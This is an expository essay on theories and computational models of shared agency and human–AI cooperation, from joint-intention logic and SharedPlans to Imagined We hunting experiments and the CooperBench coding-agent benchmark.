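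JPG(p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

Here MB means that the partners mutually believe something, □¬p means that p will never be true, MG is the mutual goal, and WMG is the weak mutual goal.

It follows that a partner who privately learns the status of the shared goal has to tell the other. Suppose Karim finds that last year's customer records are corrupt and that no backup exists, so the migration can't be completed. He can stop copying, but he now has a persistent goal of making the problem known to Ruth. Ruth keeps working even if she wonders whether he has given up. This is reasonable because she can count on him to tell her if she is wasting her time.

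A group's *joint intention* is a joint persistent goal to have done something while its members mutually believed throughout that they were doing it. Levesque and colleagues use this definition to explain why people who work together say things like "ready" and "uh-huh", which help maintain the mutual belief.

The duty to tell is a goal that each partner has, not something one owes the other, so it differs from Gilbert's joint commitment, which nobody can cancel alone. Karim's silence would show that he had lacked the goal or dropped it irrationally, but the logic does not imply that Ruth would be entitled to rebuke him.

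The theory also depends heavily on mutual belief. Anna and Boris, the two generals, could never reach it by messenger, but Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that partners always can. If we take the definition literally, two programs on an unreliable network could keep confirming each other's confirmations forever. The clause about reasons doesn't release them, because it also requires mutual belief. A designer would have to settle for something weaker, such as a single acknowledgement.

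### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal sets out when partners may stop and what they have to report, but it covers much less about how to divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, address this with a theory called SharedPlans, which extends earlier work by Grosz and Candace Sidner.

Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's dish, but they can't both use the same pan at once. Both need to know how they will make the dessert.

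According to Grosz and Kraus, a group has a collaborative plan when its members meet these conditions:

- They mutually believe in a recipe, meaning a set of actions that would get the whole thing done. The recipe may be incomplete.
- Each intends that the whole thing be done, and that the others succeed in their parts.
- They have plans for the parts. One person may have the plan for a part, as with the lasagna, or several may share it, as with the dessert.

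Grosz and Kraus's main addition to the earlier theory, which did not account for partners' commitment to each other's actions, is the intention that others succeed. Dan can't intend to make Kate's mushroom puffs, because that is her job, but he can intend *that* she make them, which gives him a reason to leave her the pan. This is close to what Bratman says about helping a fellow traveller with her luggage, and Grosz and Kraus say their theory has the features his account requires.

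They also allow for people starting before they have worked everything out. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe. She and Dan then have a partial SharedPlan, which they fill in as they talk and cook. It becomes a full SharedPlan when they have completely determined how they will make dinner.

Kate and Dan might instead pay someone else to make the dessert, which Grosz and Kraus call contracting out. Similarly, someone who changes the oil in Kate's car contributes to her maintenance plan but doesn't need to care whether the rest of the maintenance gets done. Their theory, one of the main theories of collaboration in AI, allows for helpers who aren't partners, and Ruth may want her AI agent to be one of them.

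Grosz and Kraus meant their logic as a specification for designers, not as a program to run, and they report that it had guided the design of a dialogue system. They also cite Nick Jennings, who adapted the theory of joint commitment for industrial systems made up of several programs. They take his results to show that explicit models of the partners' intentions help when information is incomplete and the environment is unpredictable. This is some evidence that such models are useful, but it doesn't show that a system without them must fail.

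### Joint activity theory

Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with technology, arrived at a similar list by asking what makes teams succeed. Their joint activity theory, as summarised in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), holds that successful teams have common ground, interpredictability and directability. Interpredictability means that partners can accurately anticipate each other's actions, and it depends on common ground. Directability means that each partner can assess what the other is doing and get them to change it when conditions change.

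Once the two date formats are common ground between Ruth and her AI agent, she can predict that it will convert the dates before comparing them. Suppose she finds a third format halfway through the copying. The agent is directable if she can interrupt it and have it deal with the new format.

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Matthew Johnson turned the theory into eight characteristics of a good partner. For example, such a partner lets others see its current state, intentions and progress. It also knows its own limits and concentrates on what matters most.

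Attig and colleagues built a questionnaire from these characteristics, and another about whether people feel they and the AI system are a team. They tested both on 409 people in three studies, which used a cooperative card game, a decision-support system and conversations with a language model. Both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones.

However, they measure how a partner seems to the person. Attig and colleagues think people won't feel part of a team unless they *perceive* the system as pursuing goals, at least to a minimal degree. A system could give that impression without having goals. Joint activity theory requires more than this impression, since everyone involved must be willing to contribute, but most of the eight characteristics concern what a partner does.

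### Cooperative AI without shared intentions

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They thought AI research had focused too much on games like chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By their rough count, 10 to 15% of machine learning papers' citations to research on interacting agents were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

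They organise the field around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means taking into account what others will do, or the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. Suppose one researcher would work on either of two problems as long as she had a collaborator, and her colleague strongly prefers one of them. If she doesn't know her colleague's preference, she may choose the other problem, and both will be worse off.

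Communication helps players coordinate when knowing each other's preferences isn't enough. In a Stag Hunt, a player who announces that she will hunt the stag gives her partner a reason to hunt it too, which gives her a reason to do what she said.

When interests conflict, saying what you will do may not be enough, because you could easily go back on it. For example, a driver in heavy traffic may be willing to let another car cross his lane, but only if the other driver can commit to moving on and not staying in front of him.

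Finally, institutions are sets of rules that make cooperation easier, from the convention of driving on one side of the road to a legal system.

Shared intention isn't one of the four. Dafoe and colleagues even count behaviour as showing understanding if it evolved to suit what others do, without any reasoning. One of their examples is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It takes only a few lines of code, and two programs that follow it will cooperate for as long as they play. So although Cooperative AI researchers want the same machines as proponents of the argument, they don't need its first premise.

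### Tomasello's proposal

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) recommends that AI researchers study how agency evolved. He thinks the ancestors of humans had a series of distinct and increasingly complex designs, and that humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. According to his book *The Evolution of Agency*, early vertebrates had goal-directed agency, early mammals intentional agency, early apes rational agency, and early humans shared agency. All four types work by feedback. The animal pursues a goal, decides how to pursue it in its present situation, and monitors whether its behaviour is working.

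According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), control came first in brains and prediction is a by-product, whereas developers of today's AI agents first train a language model to predict text and then add tools and other software so that it can control things. If shared agency has to be built on older kinds of agency, then an AI agent has the language that coordinates shared agency but may lack the shared agency itself.

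The order may not matter, though, because evolution could only modify the animals it already had, and engineers don't have that constraint. Grosz and Kraus suggest that it does matter for software, claiming that capabilities for collaboration "cannot be patched on, but must be designed in from the start". Present systems test this claim fairly directly. But even if they turned out to be good partners, Grosz and Kraus could answer that nobody had patched collaboration on, because the training data is full of examples of people collaborating.

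Tomasello's proposal is also about making AI more human-like. *The SocialAI school*, which brings his theory of shared intentionality into AI research, has the related goal of building artificial agents that can enter a human culture. Someone who only wants a database moved may not care about either goal.

### Do people need shared agency to cooperate?

The traffic example that Levesque and colleagues use to introduce their theory is a problem for the first premise. Drivers who follow the signs and the rules of the road aren't a team, but they help one another get home safely. Prices also coordinate people, on a larger scale. When a drought makes wheat scarce, flour becomes more expensive, and bakers who have never heard of the drought use less of it. This leaves more for people who need it badly enough to pay the higher price, though no one has formed an intention with anyone else.

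Defending the premise by saying that drivers and bakers merely coordinate, and that real cooperation requires a willingness to help, makes it nearly true by definition. It then no longer gives us a reason to think machines should cooperate in this sense. A machine that only had to obey traffic lights and respond to prices could be very useful.

A better defence is that rules and markets themselves depend on shared agency. On Tomasello's theory, people can have conventions and norms only because they have collective intentionality. He may be right about where institutions come from, but that doesn't mean everyone who uses an institution needs collective intentionality. For example, a driver can stop at a red light just to avoid a fine, and a self-driving car can stop without understanding fines.

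A narrower premise survives, which is that people seem to rely on shared agency mostly when a few partners have a particular task and have to deal with surprises along the way, as in moving a database. Rules work well when somebody has foreseen the situation, or when it comes up often enough for a convention to develop. But a convoy has no rule for what B should think when A makes an odd turn, and B can't work it out from the road signs or the price of petrol.

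### Serving a goal instead of sharing one

An alternative to the second premise is that a machine can help with this kind of task without sharing anyone's plan as an equal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed such a set-up in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", and researchers now often call these set-ups assistance games.

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on what the person wants. She knows what that is, but the machine has only a probability for each possibility, which it revises as it observes her actions. It chooses the action it expects to be best by her standards, taking into account what it might still learn.

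Suppose the AI agent doesn't know whether Ruth cares mainly about finishing by Friday or mainly about losing no records. When she repeats a slow check, the agent should become more confident that she cares about the records. It may then do best to ask her before skipping a damaged table. Ruth knows that the agent is learning, so she may repeat an unnecessary check to make her priorities clear. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the machine learns from someone who doesn't know or doesn't care that it is learning.

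The agent in this game has no aims except Ruth's. It doesn't bargain with her, and she doesn't have to adopt any of its intentions. If the agent helps her as well as Karim did, then a machine can cooperate closely with a person without a shared intention.

This picture partly overlaps with shared agency. The two players do best by finding the best pair of strategies, one for each of them, which is how Pacherie's team reasoners think. The machine must also keep track of what Ruth is doing and why. But it models what she wants, and doesn't need a separate idea of what "we" intend.

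A more serious limitation is that in the basic game, what Ruth wants is fixed before she and the machine begin. Kate and Dan don't start with a complete dinner in mind, and they settle much of what they share along the way. Similarly, Ruth may have no view about whether to keep customers who haven't bought anything in ten years. A machine that treats her view as a hidden fact will be looking for a preference she hasn't formed yet. Dafoe and colleagues add that people may not be sufficiently aware of their own preferences, or able to express them fully.

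The picture of a machine that serves a person's goal also works best with one person in charge. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a person and the machine that serves her a "vertical" coordination problem. They place it mostly outside Cooperative AI, which is about "horizontal" problems among people whose preferences all count. If Ruth wants speed and Karim wants completeness, there is no single "person's goal" for the machine to serve. Ruth and Karim could settle it between themselves and tell the machine what they decided, but then they would be doing the part that needs shared agency.

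### Having, modelling and behaving

The argument's second premise is that a machine must have shared agency *or* model it, and people who make the argument often conflate the two. A more modest claim is that machines should behave *as if* they had shared intentions. These three claims need different evidence.

The claim that a machine should have shared intentions means that something in it should be its half of an intention it shares with a person. The formal theories come close to this, since they define joint intentions in terms of beliefs and goals, and a designer might build a system with states that play those roles. But the logic can't establish whether such states would really be beliefs and goals. Humans cooperate by having shared intentions, but this is weak evidence that machines must do so too, unless nothing else can serve the same purpose.

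Modelling a shared intention is different from having one. A self-driving car that sees two people carrying a sofa across the road should work out that they are carrying it together, because if one stops, the other will too, but the car doesn't intend to move the sofa. Fan and colleagues' program estimated what two people openly shared without taking part in any activity with them. Later programs use Bayesian inference to work out a group's joint goal. A machine could also use such a model to exploit the people it worked with.

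Better modelling doesn't always produce more cooperation, either. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a fixed number of times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If both know the length of the game, and know enough about what the other knows, they will never cooperate. Players who can't follow each other's reasoning that far may do better.

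The claim about behaviour has the most direct support. The convoy stays together if the drivers signal, wait and keep each other in sight, and A's thoughts, if A has any, make no difference to B's journey. A programmer could give Ruth's AI agent a rule to message her whenever it finds that the job is finished or impossible, and the agent would then do most of what the theory of joint persistent goals requires.

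But suppose the agent discovers that the copying will succeed but take three weeks, not the three days Ruth expects. The job is neither finished nor impossible, so the rule doesn't apply, and the agent carries on without telling her. Karim would have told her, because he cared about what they were trying to do and could see that the delay would affect it. The programmer can add a rule about delays, but Ruth most needs a partner when something happens that nobody thought to write a rule for.

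## How can a machine work out what "we" are trying to do?

A partner who understands the shared goal doesn't need a rule for every surprise. If Ruth's AI agent had worked out that she wanted to switch databases this week, it could have recognized for itself that a three-week copying job was a problem. The logical theories of the 1990s described what such a partner would have to believe and intend, but gave less detail on how it could find out what the others wanted. More recently, some cognitive scientists have treated this as an inference problem. Their programs observe what everyone does and calculate which shared goal would best explain it.

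### Running a plan backwards

These programs build on a model of how one person makes sense of another's actions, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called inverse planning in 2009.

Ordinary planning goes from a goal to an action. Suppose a woman gets up from her desk, with the coffee machine to her left and the printer to her right. If she wants coffee, stepping left is worth more to her than stepping right. The model assumes that she usually takes the better step but not always, since she may be distracted or may know something the observer doesn't. It uses a rule called soft-max, under which an action becomes exponentially more likely as its expected utility rises:

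P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action, given the goal)

The number β represents how reliably she chooses the best step. If β is zero, she steps at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always taking the best step. Suppose stepping left is worth one unit more than stepping right if she wants coffee, and one unit less if she is going to the printer. With β at 1, she steps left 73% of the time when she wants coffee and 27% of the time when she wants the printer.

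Someone who sees her step left can run this backwards using Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely each goal was beforehand by how well it predicts what she did:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

If both goals were equally likely at first, the observer should now be 73% confident that she wants coffee. With β at 4, the same step would justify 98% confidence, because someone that reliable would rarely step the wrong way.

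### One mind for two people

Inverse planning gets harder when the woman has a partner. If she and a colleague are carrying a table, her best step depends on what he is about to do, which depends on what he expects from her. A model of her mind must then include a model of his, which must include another model of hers. We could stop the nesting after a level or two, as Fan and colleagues did in their model of people watching each other.

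The alternative is to model the two people as a single joint agent that controls both bodies, much as a person controls two hands. Its position is the pair of their positions, and each of its actions combines one move from each person. If each person can step in four directions or stay still, the joint agent has 25 possible actions. Soft-max and Bayes' rule then work as before, with "we" in place of "she".

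This agent is imaginary. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021), each partner separately imagines how someone looking down on the task from above would direct everybody, then does the part this director would assign. The partners may imagine slightly different directors, but they coordinate smoothly once their versions match.

### Cooperating, competing and sharing out the work

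In 2016, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the idea of a joint mind to model how people decide whether to cooperate or compete. Tang, Gong and colleagues explain in *Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting* (2022) that a cooperating player in this model finds the joint plan that would earn the most for the team. She then works out how likely she should be to take each action by adding up its probabilities across everything the others might do. For example, if the joint plan gives a probability of 0.1 that both players step left and 0.5 that she steps left while her partner steps right, she should step left with probability 0.6.

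In larger groups, it may also be unclear who is cooperating with whom. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) designed nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. Any hunter could catch a hare alone for one point, but the stags ran from nearby hunters, so hunters had to corner them. People watched the scenes and judged which hunters were working together. The researchers compared these judgements with those of a program that inferred the groups by inverse planning.

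Partners who agree on a goal still have to divide up the work. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) address this with an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation, which they tested in simulated kitchens inspired by the video game *Overcooked*. The cooks are programs that can't send each other messages and have never trained together. To make a salad, for example, they have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put them on one plate and deliver it.

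Each cook keeps a probability for every way of assigning cooks to sub-tasks. If two cooks have a tomato and a lettuce to chop, there are four ways, since both can chop the tomato, both can chop the lettuce, or they can take one each, either way round. A cook starts by ruling out sub-tasks nobody can begin yet and favouring those that would take the least time. After every move, it updates the probabilities according to how well each assignment predicts what all the cooks just did.

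The cook then acts on the most likely assignment. If that assignment gives its partner a different sub-task, the cook predicts where the partner will go and plans around it. If they are both assigned to the tomato, the cook plans as if one mind controlled them both and does its own part. Cooks that planned this way could discover useful tricks, such as passing food across a counter.

Each cook interprets its own moves as an outsider would, without giving special weight to what it privately meant to do. All the cooks therefore reason from the same public evidence.

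Pairs of these cooks took 35 steps on average, compared with 71 for cooks that each chose whatever they could finish soonest and 72 for cooks that never worked on the same sub-task. Most of this advantage came from good starting guesses, since cooks that never updated their guesses from what their partners did took only 38 steps. Cooks that learned from their partners but started by treating every assignment as equally likely took 50. Learning from partners helped more in teams of three, where it saved about seven steps.

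Bayesian Delegation also did better than the alternatives when its partner used a different algorithm, and its inferences about who was doing what resembled those of people who watched the cooks.

### The Imagined We

The Imagined We deals with a different difficulty, which is how partners settle on one of several equally good goals. Imagine a field with a few stags in it, all too fast for a hunter to catch alone. The hunters can't talk, but they have to choose one stag together and stay with it. Ning Tang, Stephanie Stacy and others published a model of this in 2020. In the version that Tang and colleagues describe, each hunter repeats three steps:

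1. *Sample a goal.* The hunter has a probability for each stag being the one that "we" are after. It draws a stag at random according to these probabilities.
2. *Plan jointly.* It works out what a single mind in control of all the hunters would have each of them do to catch that stag. It then does its own part.
3. *Update.* It observes what every hunter did, including itself, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Then it samples again.

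For example, suppose two hunters are choosing between stags A and B, and both give each stag a probability of 0.5. The first hunter takes a step that has probability 0.6 if the joint goal is A and 0.3 if it is B. The second hunter's step has probability 0.4 if the goal is A and 0.5 if it is B. The pair of steps therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under A and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 under B. Dividing 0.24 by the total of 0.39 gives A a new probability of about 0.62.

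Next, both hunters take steps that each have probability 0.6 under A and 0.3 under B. Together, the two steps have probability 0.36 under A and 0.09 under B, so they are four times as likely if the hunters are after A. The probability that they are after A rises to about 0.86.

Both hunters saw all four steps, so both arrive at 0.86. At the start, they would have sampled the same stag only half the time. Now they will do so about 77% of the time, and when they both chase A, their steps become further evidence for A. Neither hunter proposed A, but a few early steps happened to favour it, and the hunters' inferences from those steps led them both towards it.

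If each hunter instead tried to join the other, they would tend to swap targets, like two people who keep stepping aside in the same direction in a corridor. The second hunter's first step fitted B slightly better, so the first hunter would lean towards B. The first hunter's step fitted A better, so the second hunter would lean towards A. The Imagined We avoids this because both hunters consider the same pair of steps and ask which target "we" are pursuing.

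When we multiplied 0.6 by 0.4, we assumed that the hunters' steps were independent, meaning that once we know the goal is A and where everyone stands, one hunter's step gives no further information about the other's. Bayesian Delegation multiplies the cooks' probabilities in the same way. This makes the calculation easy, but it can miss how the steps in a joint plan depend on each other. Suppose the best way to corner a stag is for one hunter to go left and the other right, and it doesn't matter who does which. Each hunter goes left half the time, so multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that both go left, although the plan never has them do that.

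### Bratman or Gilbert?

Tang and colleagues think Kleiman-Weiner's model fits Bratman's idea of meshing plans, while Gilbert's account of joint commitment directly inspired their own model. They also think the imaginary planner in Bayesian Delegation resembles shared intention, but point out that Bayesian Delegation isn't about joint commitment.

Bayesian Delegation seems to me to be the closest of the three to Bratman.

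The cooks have different parts, and they adjust their parts to each other as they go. But Bratman's partners also intend to succeed through each other's intentions, and nothing in a cook corresponds to that. The Imagined We takes from Gilbert the idea that people can intend something as a body. In one respect it is more like Searle's account, because each hunter's "we" exists only in its own program and would exist even if the other hunters weren't cooperating.

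| | What does each agent infer? | When does it plan as one mind? | Nearest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Whether the others are cooperating or competing | When it cooperates | Bratman |
| Bayesian Delegation | Who is working on which sub-task | When it shares a sub-task with a partner | Bratman |
| Imagined We | Which goal "we" are pursuing | Always | Gilbert |

### Hunting with people

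The 2020 experiments used only pairs of simulated hunters. According to Stacy and colleagues, the partners could commit to one of many goals even with noisy observations and uncertain models.

To see whether people hunt in a similar way, Tang and colleagues put 33 students into 11 teams of three. Each student steered a dot with a game controller and could communicate only by moving. The teams hunted one, two or four stags, which moved faster than the dots. The whole team scored a point whenever any member touched a stag.

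Tang and colleagues compared the students with the Imagined We and a rival called Reward Sharing. Reward Sharing hunters have no representation of a joint goal. Each receives the team's points as its own and learns by trial and error how to get more. These hunters trained separately for each number of stags.

Students scored more with four stags than with one or two, while the Imagined We hunters did about equally well with any number. The Reward Sharing hunters did worse each time the number of stags went up. Students also had the largest share of long touches, followed by the Imagined We hunters and then the Reward Sharing hunters. Long touches suggest that the hunters have cornered a stag rather than brushed past it. This comparison was added afterward, and neither the students nor the programs had been told to aim for long touches.

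The evidence that the Reward Sharing hunters lacked a consistent goal is more mixed. Tang and colleagues measured how widely each team spread its touches among the stags. With two stags, Imagined We teams concentrated most on one stag, followed by the students and then the Reward Sharing teams. But with four stags, the Reward Sharing teams concentrated more than either of the others. The students and the Imagined We teams didn't differ significantly with four stags, so they still resemble each other. But it is hard to argue from this result that Reward Sharing teams fail because their members pursue different stags.

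In a further test, Tang and colleagues removed one student from each recorded hunt and put a program in the student's place. The team's touches stayed closer to the original pattern with an Imagined We hunter than with a Reward Sharing one. But the recorded stags didn't run away from the program, and the other two hunters were also recordings that couldn't respond to it, so any cooperation was one-way.

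*Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) later removed this limitation by having people and programs hunt together live. Imagined We hunters could cooperate with people, but Reward Sharing hunters could not. Teams that mixed people with Imagined We hunters performed much like all-human teams, and people had a similar experience of being in a team. Both performance and this experience got worse as Reward Sharing hunters replaced more of the people. Observers rated every member of the human and Imagined We teams as contributing a lot to the catch, including those far from the prey.

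Tang and colleagues' demonstrations show how this can happen. In one, an Imagined We hunter chases the same prey as one person, then switches to a different one just as the second person joins the first. It eventually returns to the prey that both people are chasing. In another, two people chase the same prey while a Reward Sharing hunter keeps chasing a different one. One person then gives up on the shared prey, and all three end up chasing different ones. These are selected examples, but the second suggests that a bad partner can break up the cooperation between the people on its team.

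### Is sharing rewards enough?

The hunting experiments test shared intention against shared rewards less directly than they seem to. In the 2022 study, the Imagined We hunters' joint plan for chasing one stag came from the same reward-sharing algorithm that their rivals used. The Imagined We added a way to choose the stag and the assumption that all three hunters were after the same one. The Reward Sharing hunters had to learn for themselves that sticking to one stag works better. The results are good evidence that assuming a single goal helps hunters when the assumption is true, but a better learning algorithm might learn to stick to one stag without being given that assumption.

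The assumption can also make a team perform worse. Tang and colleagues suggest that the students did better with four stags because two of them could keep control of one stag while the third went after another. Imagined We hunters can't split up this way, since each always treats all three as one group. Bayesian Delegation can represent such a split, but it has no equivalent of the commitment that kept the Imagined We hunters together.

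A more general weakness of sharing rewards is that it encourages free-riding. Suppose that two hunters already have an 80% chance of catching a stag and that a third would raise it to 90%. If each hunter gets one point for a catch, whether or not it helps, joining in gains the third hunter 0.1 points on average. If the effort of chasing outweighs that, say by taking away 0.2 points, the third hunter does better to stay where it is. The other two then each miss out on the 0.1 points they would have gained on average from its help.

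Tang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Minglu Zhao and others in which the algorithm behind the Reward Sharing hunters had difficulty with free-riders. In *Imagined We*, Zhao (2023) wrote about the wider gap between human cooperation and programs that learn from rewards in groups. Imagined We hunters don't free-ride, but that is because the model assumes cooperation. Each hunter does whatever part "we" would give it, without calculating whether the effort is worthwhile for itself.

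Programs that learn together can also have trouble with people for a simpler reason: people don't play the way the programs do. A program that trains only with copies of itself can learn habits that nobody else would expect. Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 in another game based on *Overcooked*. Programs trained with copies of themselves cooperated well with those copies but less well with people, and programs trained with a model of human play did better with people.

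Another solution to this problem is to infer the partner's goal, which lets a program adapt during the game. But these inferences depend on assumptions about how people act, and they will be poor if a person's moves make no sense under any goal the program considers.

### What "the glass!" means

The hunters could use only movement, but partners can usually talk. Stacy and colleagues describe two people at a table. One exclaims "the glass!" and the other immediately moves her glass away from the edge. The speaker doesn't mention the edge or ask anyone to move anything, and there may also be a pair of eyeglasses on the table. The listener understands because she considers what would matter to both of them and which of them can act on it.

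In Stacy and colleagues' model, a signal is an attempt to change what "we" intend. They tested it with a game in which two players try to reach a target item, but only one, the signaller, knows which item it is. Both players gain 8 points if either reaches it, and both lose 1 point for every step taken. The signaller can fetch the item herself, give up, or send a signal that names one shape or one colour. Sending a signal doesn't reduce either player's score.

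The signaller chooses a signal by its expected utility, just as the woman at her desk chose a step. A signal doesn't move anything, so the model gets its utility from what is likely to happen next. Each signal would change the probabilities of the joint goals, which would make some actions more likely, and those actions have costs and rewards. In symbols:

P(action | signal) = Σ P(action | joint goal) × P(joint goal | signal)

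The sum runs over all the goals that "we" might have.

Suppose a red circle is beside the signaller and a red square is beside the receiver. The signal "red" fits both. But if the target were the circle, the signaller would have picked it up herself, so the receiver should go to the square.

Stacy and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones in cases where signalling was the best thing to do. With nine items on the board and only three shapes and three colours, most signals are very ambiguous. The full model, which combines reasoning about the choice of words with reasoning about who is better placed to fetch each item, earned about 72% of what two perfectly informed players would have earned. A model whose receiver reasoned only about the choice of words earned about 4%, mainly because its signallers gave up. A model based only on who was better placed to fetch each item earned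 about 19%.

The full model also needed few levels of "I think that you think". With six items, its simplest version scored 78% or 64% of the maximum, depending on where a barrier stood. The words-only model scored no more than 50%, even with more levels of reasoning. This supports the idea from research on common ground that partners can avoid such layered reasoning by relying on what they share. But both simulated players were programs of the same kind, and Stacy and colleagues accept that the result would be relevant to everyday language only if people behave similarly.

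### Do partners need to imagine a "we"?

Someone could accept all these results and still doubt that partners need a joint mind. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) found that teams in a cooperative game performed significantly better with programs that represented other players' intentions than with programs that didn't, whether the programs' partners were people or other programs. This is good evidence that it helps to work out what one's partners intend, but that requires much less than imagining a single agent made up of everybody.

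Hunting together may also be a poor test of how much thought cooperation takes. Scientists have often assumed that animals need large brains and some theory of mind to hunt in complementary roles. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* points out that animals with smaller brains, such as birds, have been found to do it too. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) reject the view that joint agency is uniquely human and argue that cooperative behaviour varies enormously.

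If birds can hunt together without imagining a "we", then a team's success in catching prey doesn't show that its members imagine one. Better evidence for the Imagined We is that its hunters and the students both stayed effective when there were more targets to choose from. But this shows only that the model produces behaviour similar to the students'. People might follow a simpler rule, such as chasing whichever stag already has the most hunters near it, and an experiment would have to test that rule against the model to exclude it.

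### What the models leave out

The worlds in these experiments are tiny. Planning for everyone at once also quickly requires a lot of computation, since ten agents with five moves each have nearly ten million joint moves. In the hunting and cooking games, everyone can see everything that happens, so the partners have nearly perfect common ground. Ruth and her AI agent have less common ground. If she decides in a meeting to postpone the switch, the agent won't know, and they will have different ideas of what "we" are trying to do until one of them mentions it.

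Somebody also has to list the possible goals in advance. An Imagined We hunter can work out which of four stags "we" are after, but it can't suggest a different activity, such as fishing. Ruth and Karim might realise halfway through the migration that they would rather delete the old customers than move them. A program could infer this new goal only if it was already on the list.

The Imagined We represents joint commitment as agreement between the partners' beliefs about what "we" intend. This agreement has a kind of stability, because each partner's actions give the others more reason to continue. But it omits most of what Gilbert means by joint commitment. Tang and colleagues describe her view that no party can cancel a joint commitment alone and that each may demand that the others continue, but their algorithm includes neither feature.

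People's commitments may also depend on their social setting in ways the model doesn't capture. In the Imagined We, a hunter stays with a goal only because the evidence so far favours it. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had participants pursue one of two equally desirable goals in a series of games, and found that social context affected how strongly people committed, what they committed to and when, even in tasks they did alone.

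An Imagined We hunter in Rom's place on the road to the shops would treat Queenie's stopping as evidence that "we" may not be going to the shops after all. If she stood there long enough, it would conclude that "we" have some other goal and would stop too. Rom, however, thinks they are still on their way to the shops, and that this is why Queenie shouldn't have stopped.

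## How well do people and present AI systems work together?

The simulated hunters that modeled their group as a joint agent, a "we," had a small field and a fixed list of goals. Most AI systems that people work with today run on language models, and few of them contain anything like an explicit joint agent. They may still have picked up some habits of partnership from the human conversation in their training data.

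A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, particularly when making decisions (cited in Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*). People may still have done better with AI than without it. Suppose a clerk spots 70% of forged signatures, a program spots 90%, and the two together spot 80%. The program helps the clerk, but it would spot more forgeries alone.

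An average like this doesn't explain why the teams fell short. To find out, we need experiments that record how partners divide the work, what they tell each other and where they go wrong.

### Two coding agents with overlapping work

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether two AI agents can share programming work. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. In one example, both have to change the part of an image library that saves images, one to make the images editable and the other to add backups.

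Each agent sees only the description of its own feature. The agents work at the same time on separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's code. At the end, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests.

The features are always compatible, because the researchers wrote code that implements them all together. But in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted, so agents that don't coordinate are likely to write conflicting code.

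For comparison, Khatua and colleagues also gave both features to a single agent. The table shows how many tasks each model completed alone and in a pair.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed by a pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3 | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues variously put the loss at an average of 30%, about 50% for the leading models, and 41% after accounting for task difficulty. On the counts in the table, the five models together lost 46%. The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

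Diyi Yang, the senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the main bottleneck is social intelligence, not coding skill. The table somewhat supports this, since MiniMax-M2 coded much better than either Qwen model alone, but its success rate fell proportionally more when it had a partner.

However, CooperBench doesn't compare the agents with pairs of people. Khatua and colleagues point out that adding teammates usually makes human teams more productive. But human programmers can usually look at each other's code, and two people who could only exchange messages might also do worse than one person who wrote both features.

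The instructions may also have contributed to the gap. Each agent was told to implement its own feature and prevent conflicting edits, and that somebody would merge the results, but neither was told to make sure that both features worked. This is closer to asking two strangers not to collide on a pavement than to asking two friends to take a walk together.

All five models date from 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then. The size of the gap may be very different for current models, so the kinds of mistakes the agents made are probably more informative than the percentages.

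### What went wrong between the agents

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. But the pairs succeeded about as often when Khatua and colleagues took the messaging tool away.

The messages did help the agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents passed the tests in 20% of tasks when they could send messages and 14% when they couldn't. Khatua and colleagues then used more forgiving ways of merging, including a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts, and both figures rose to 28%. So the messages mostly prevented conflicts that software could have resolved afterwards.

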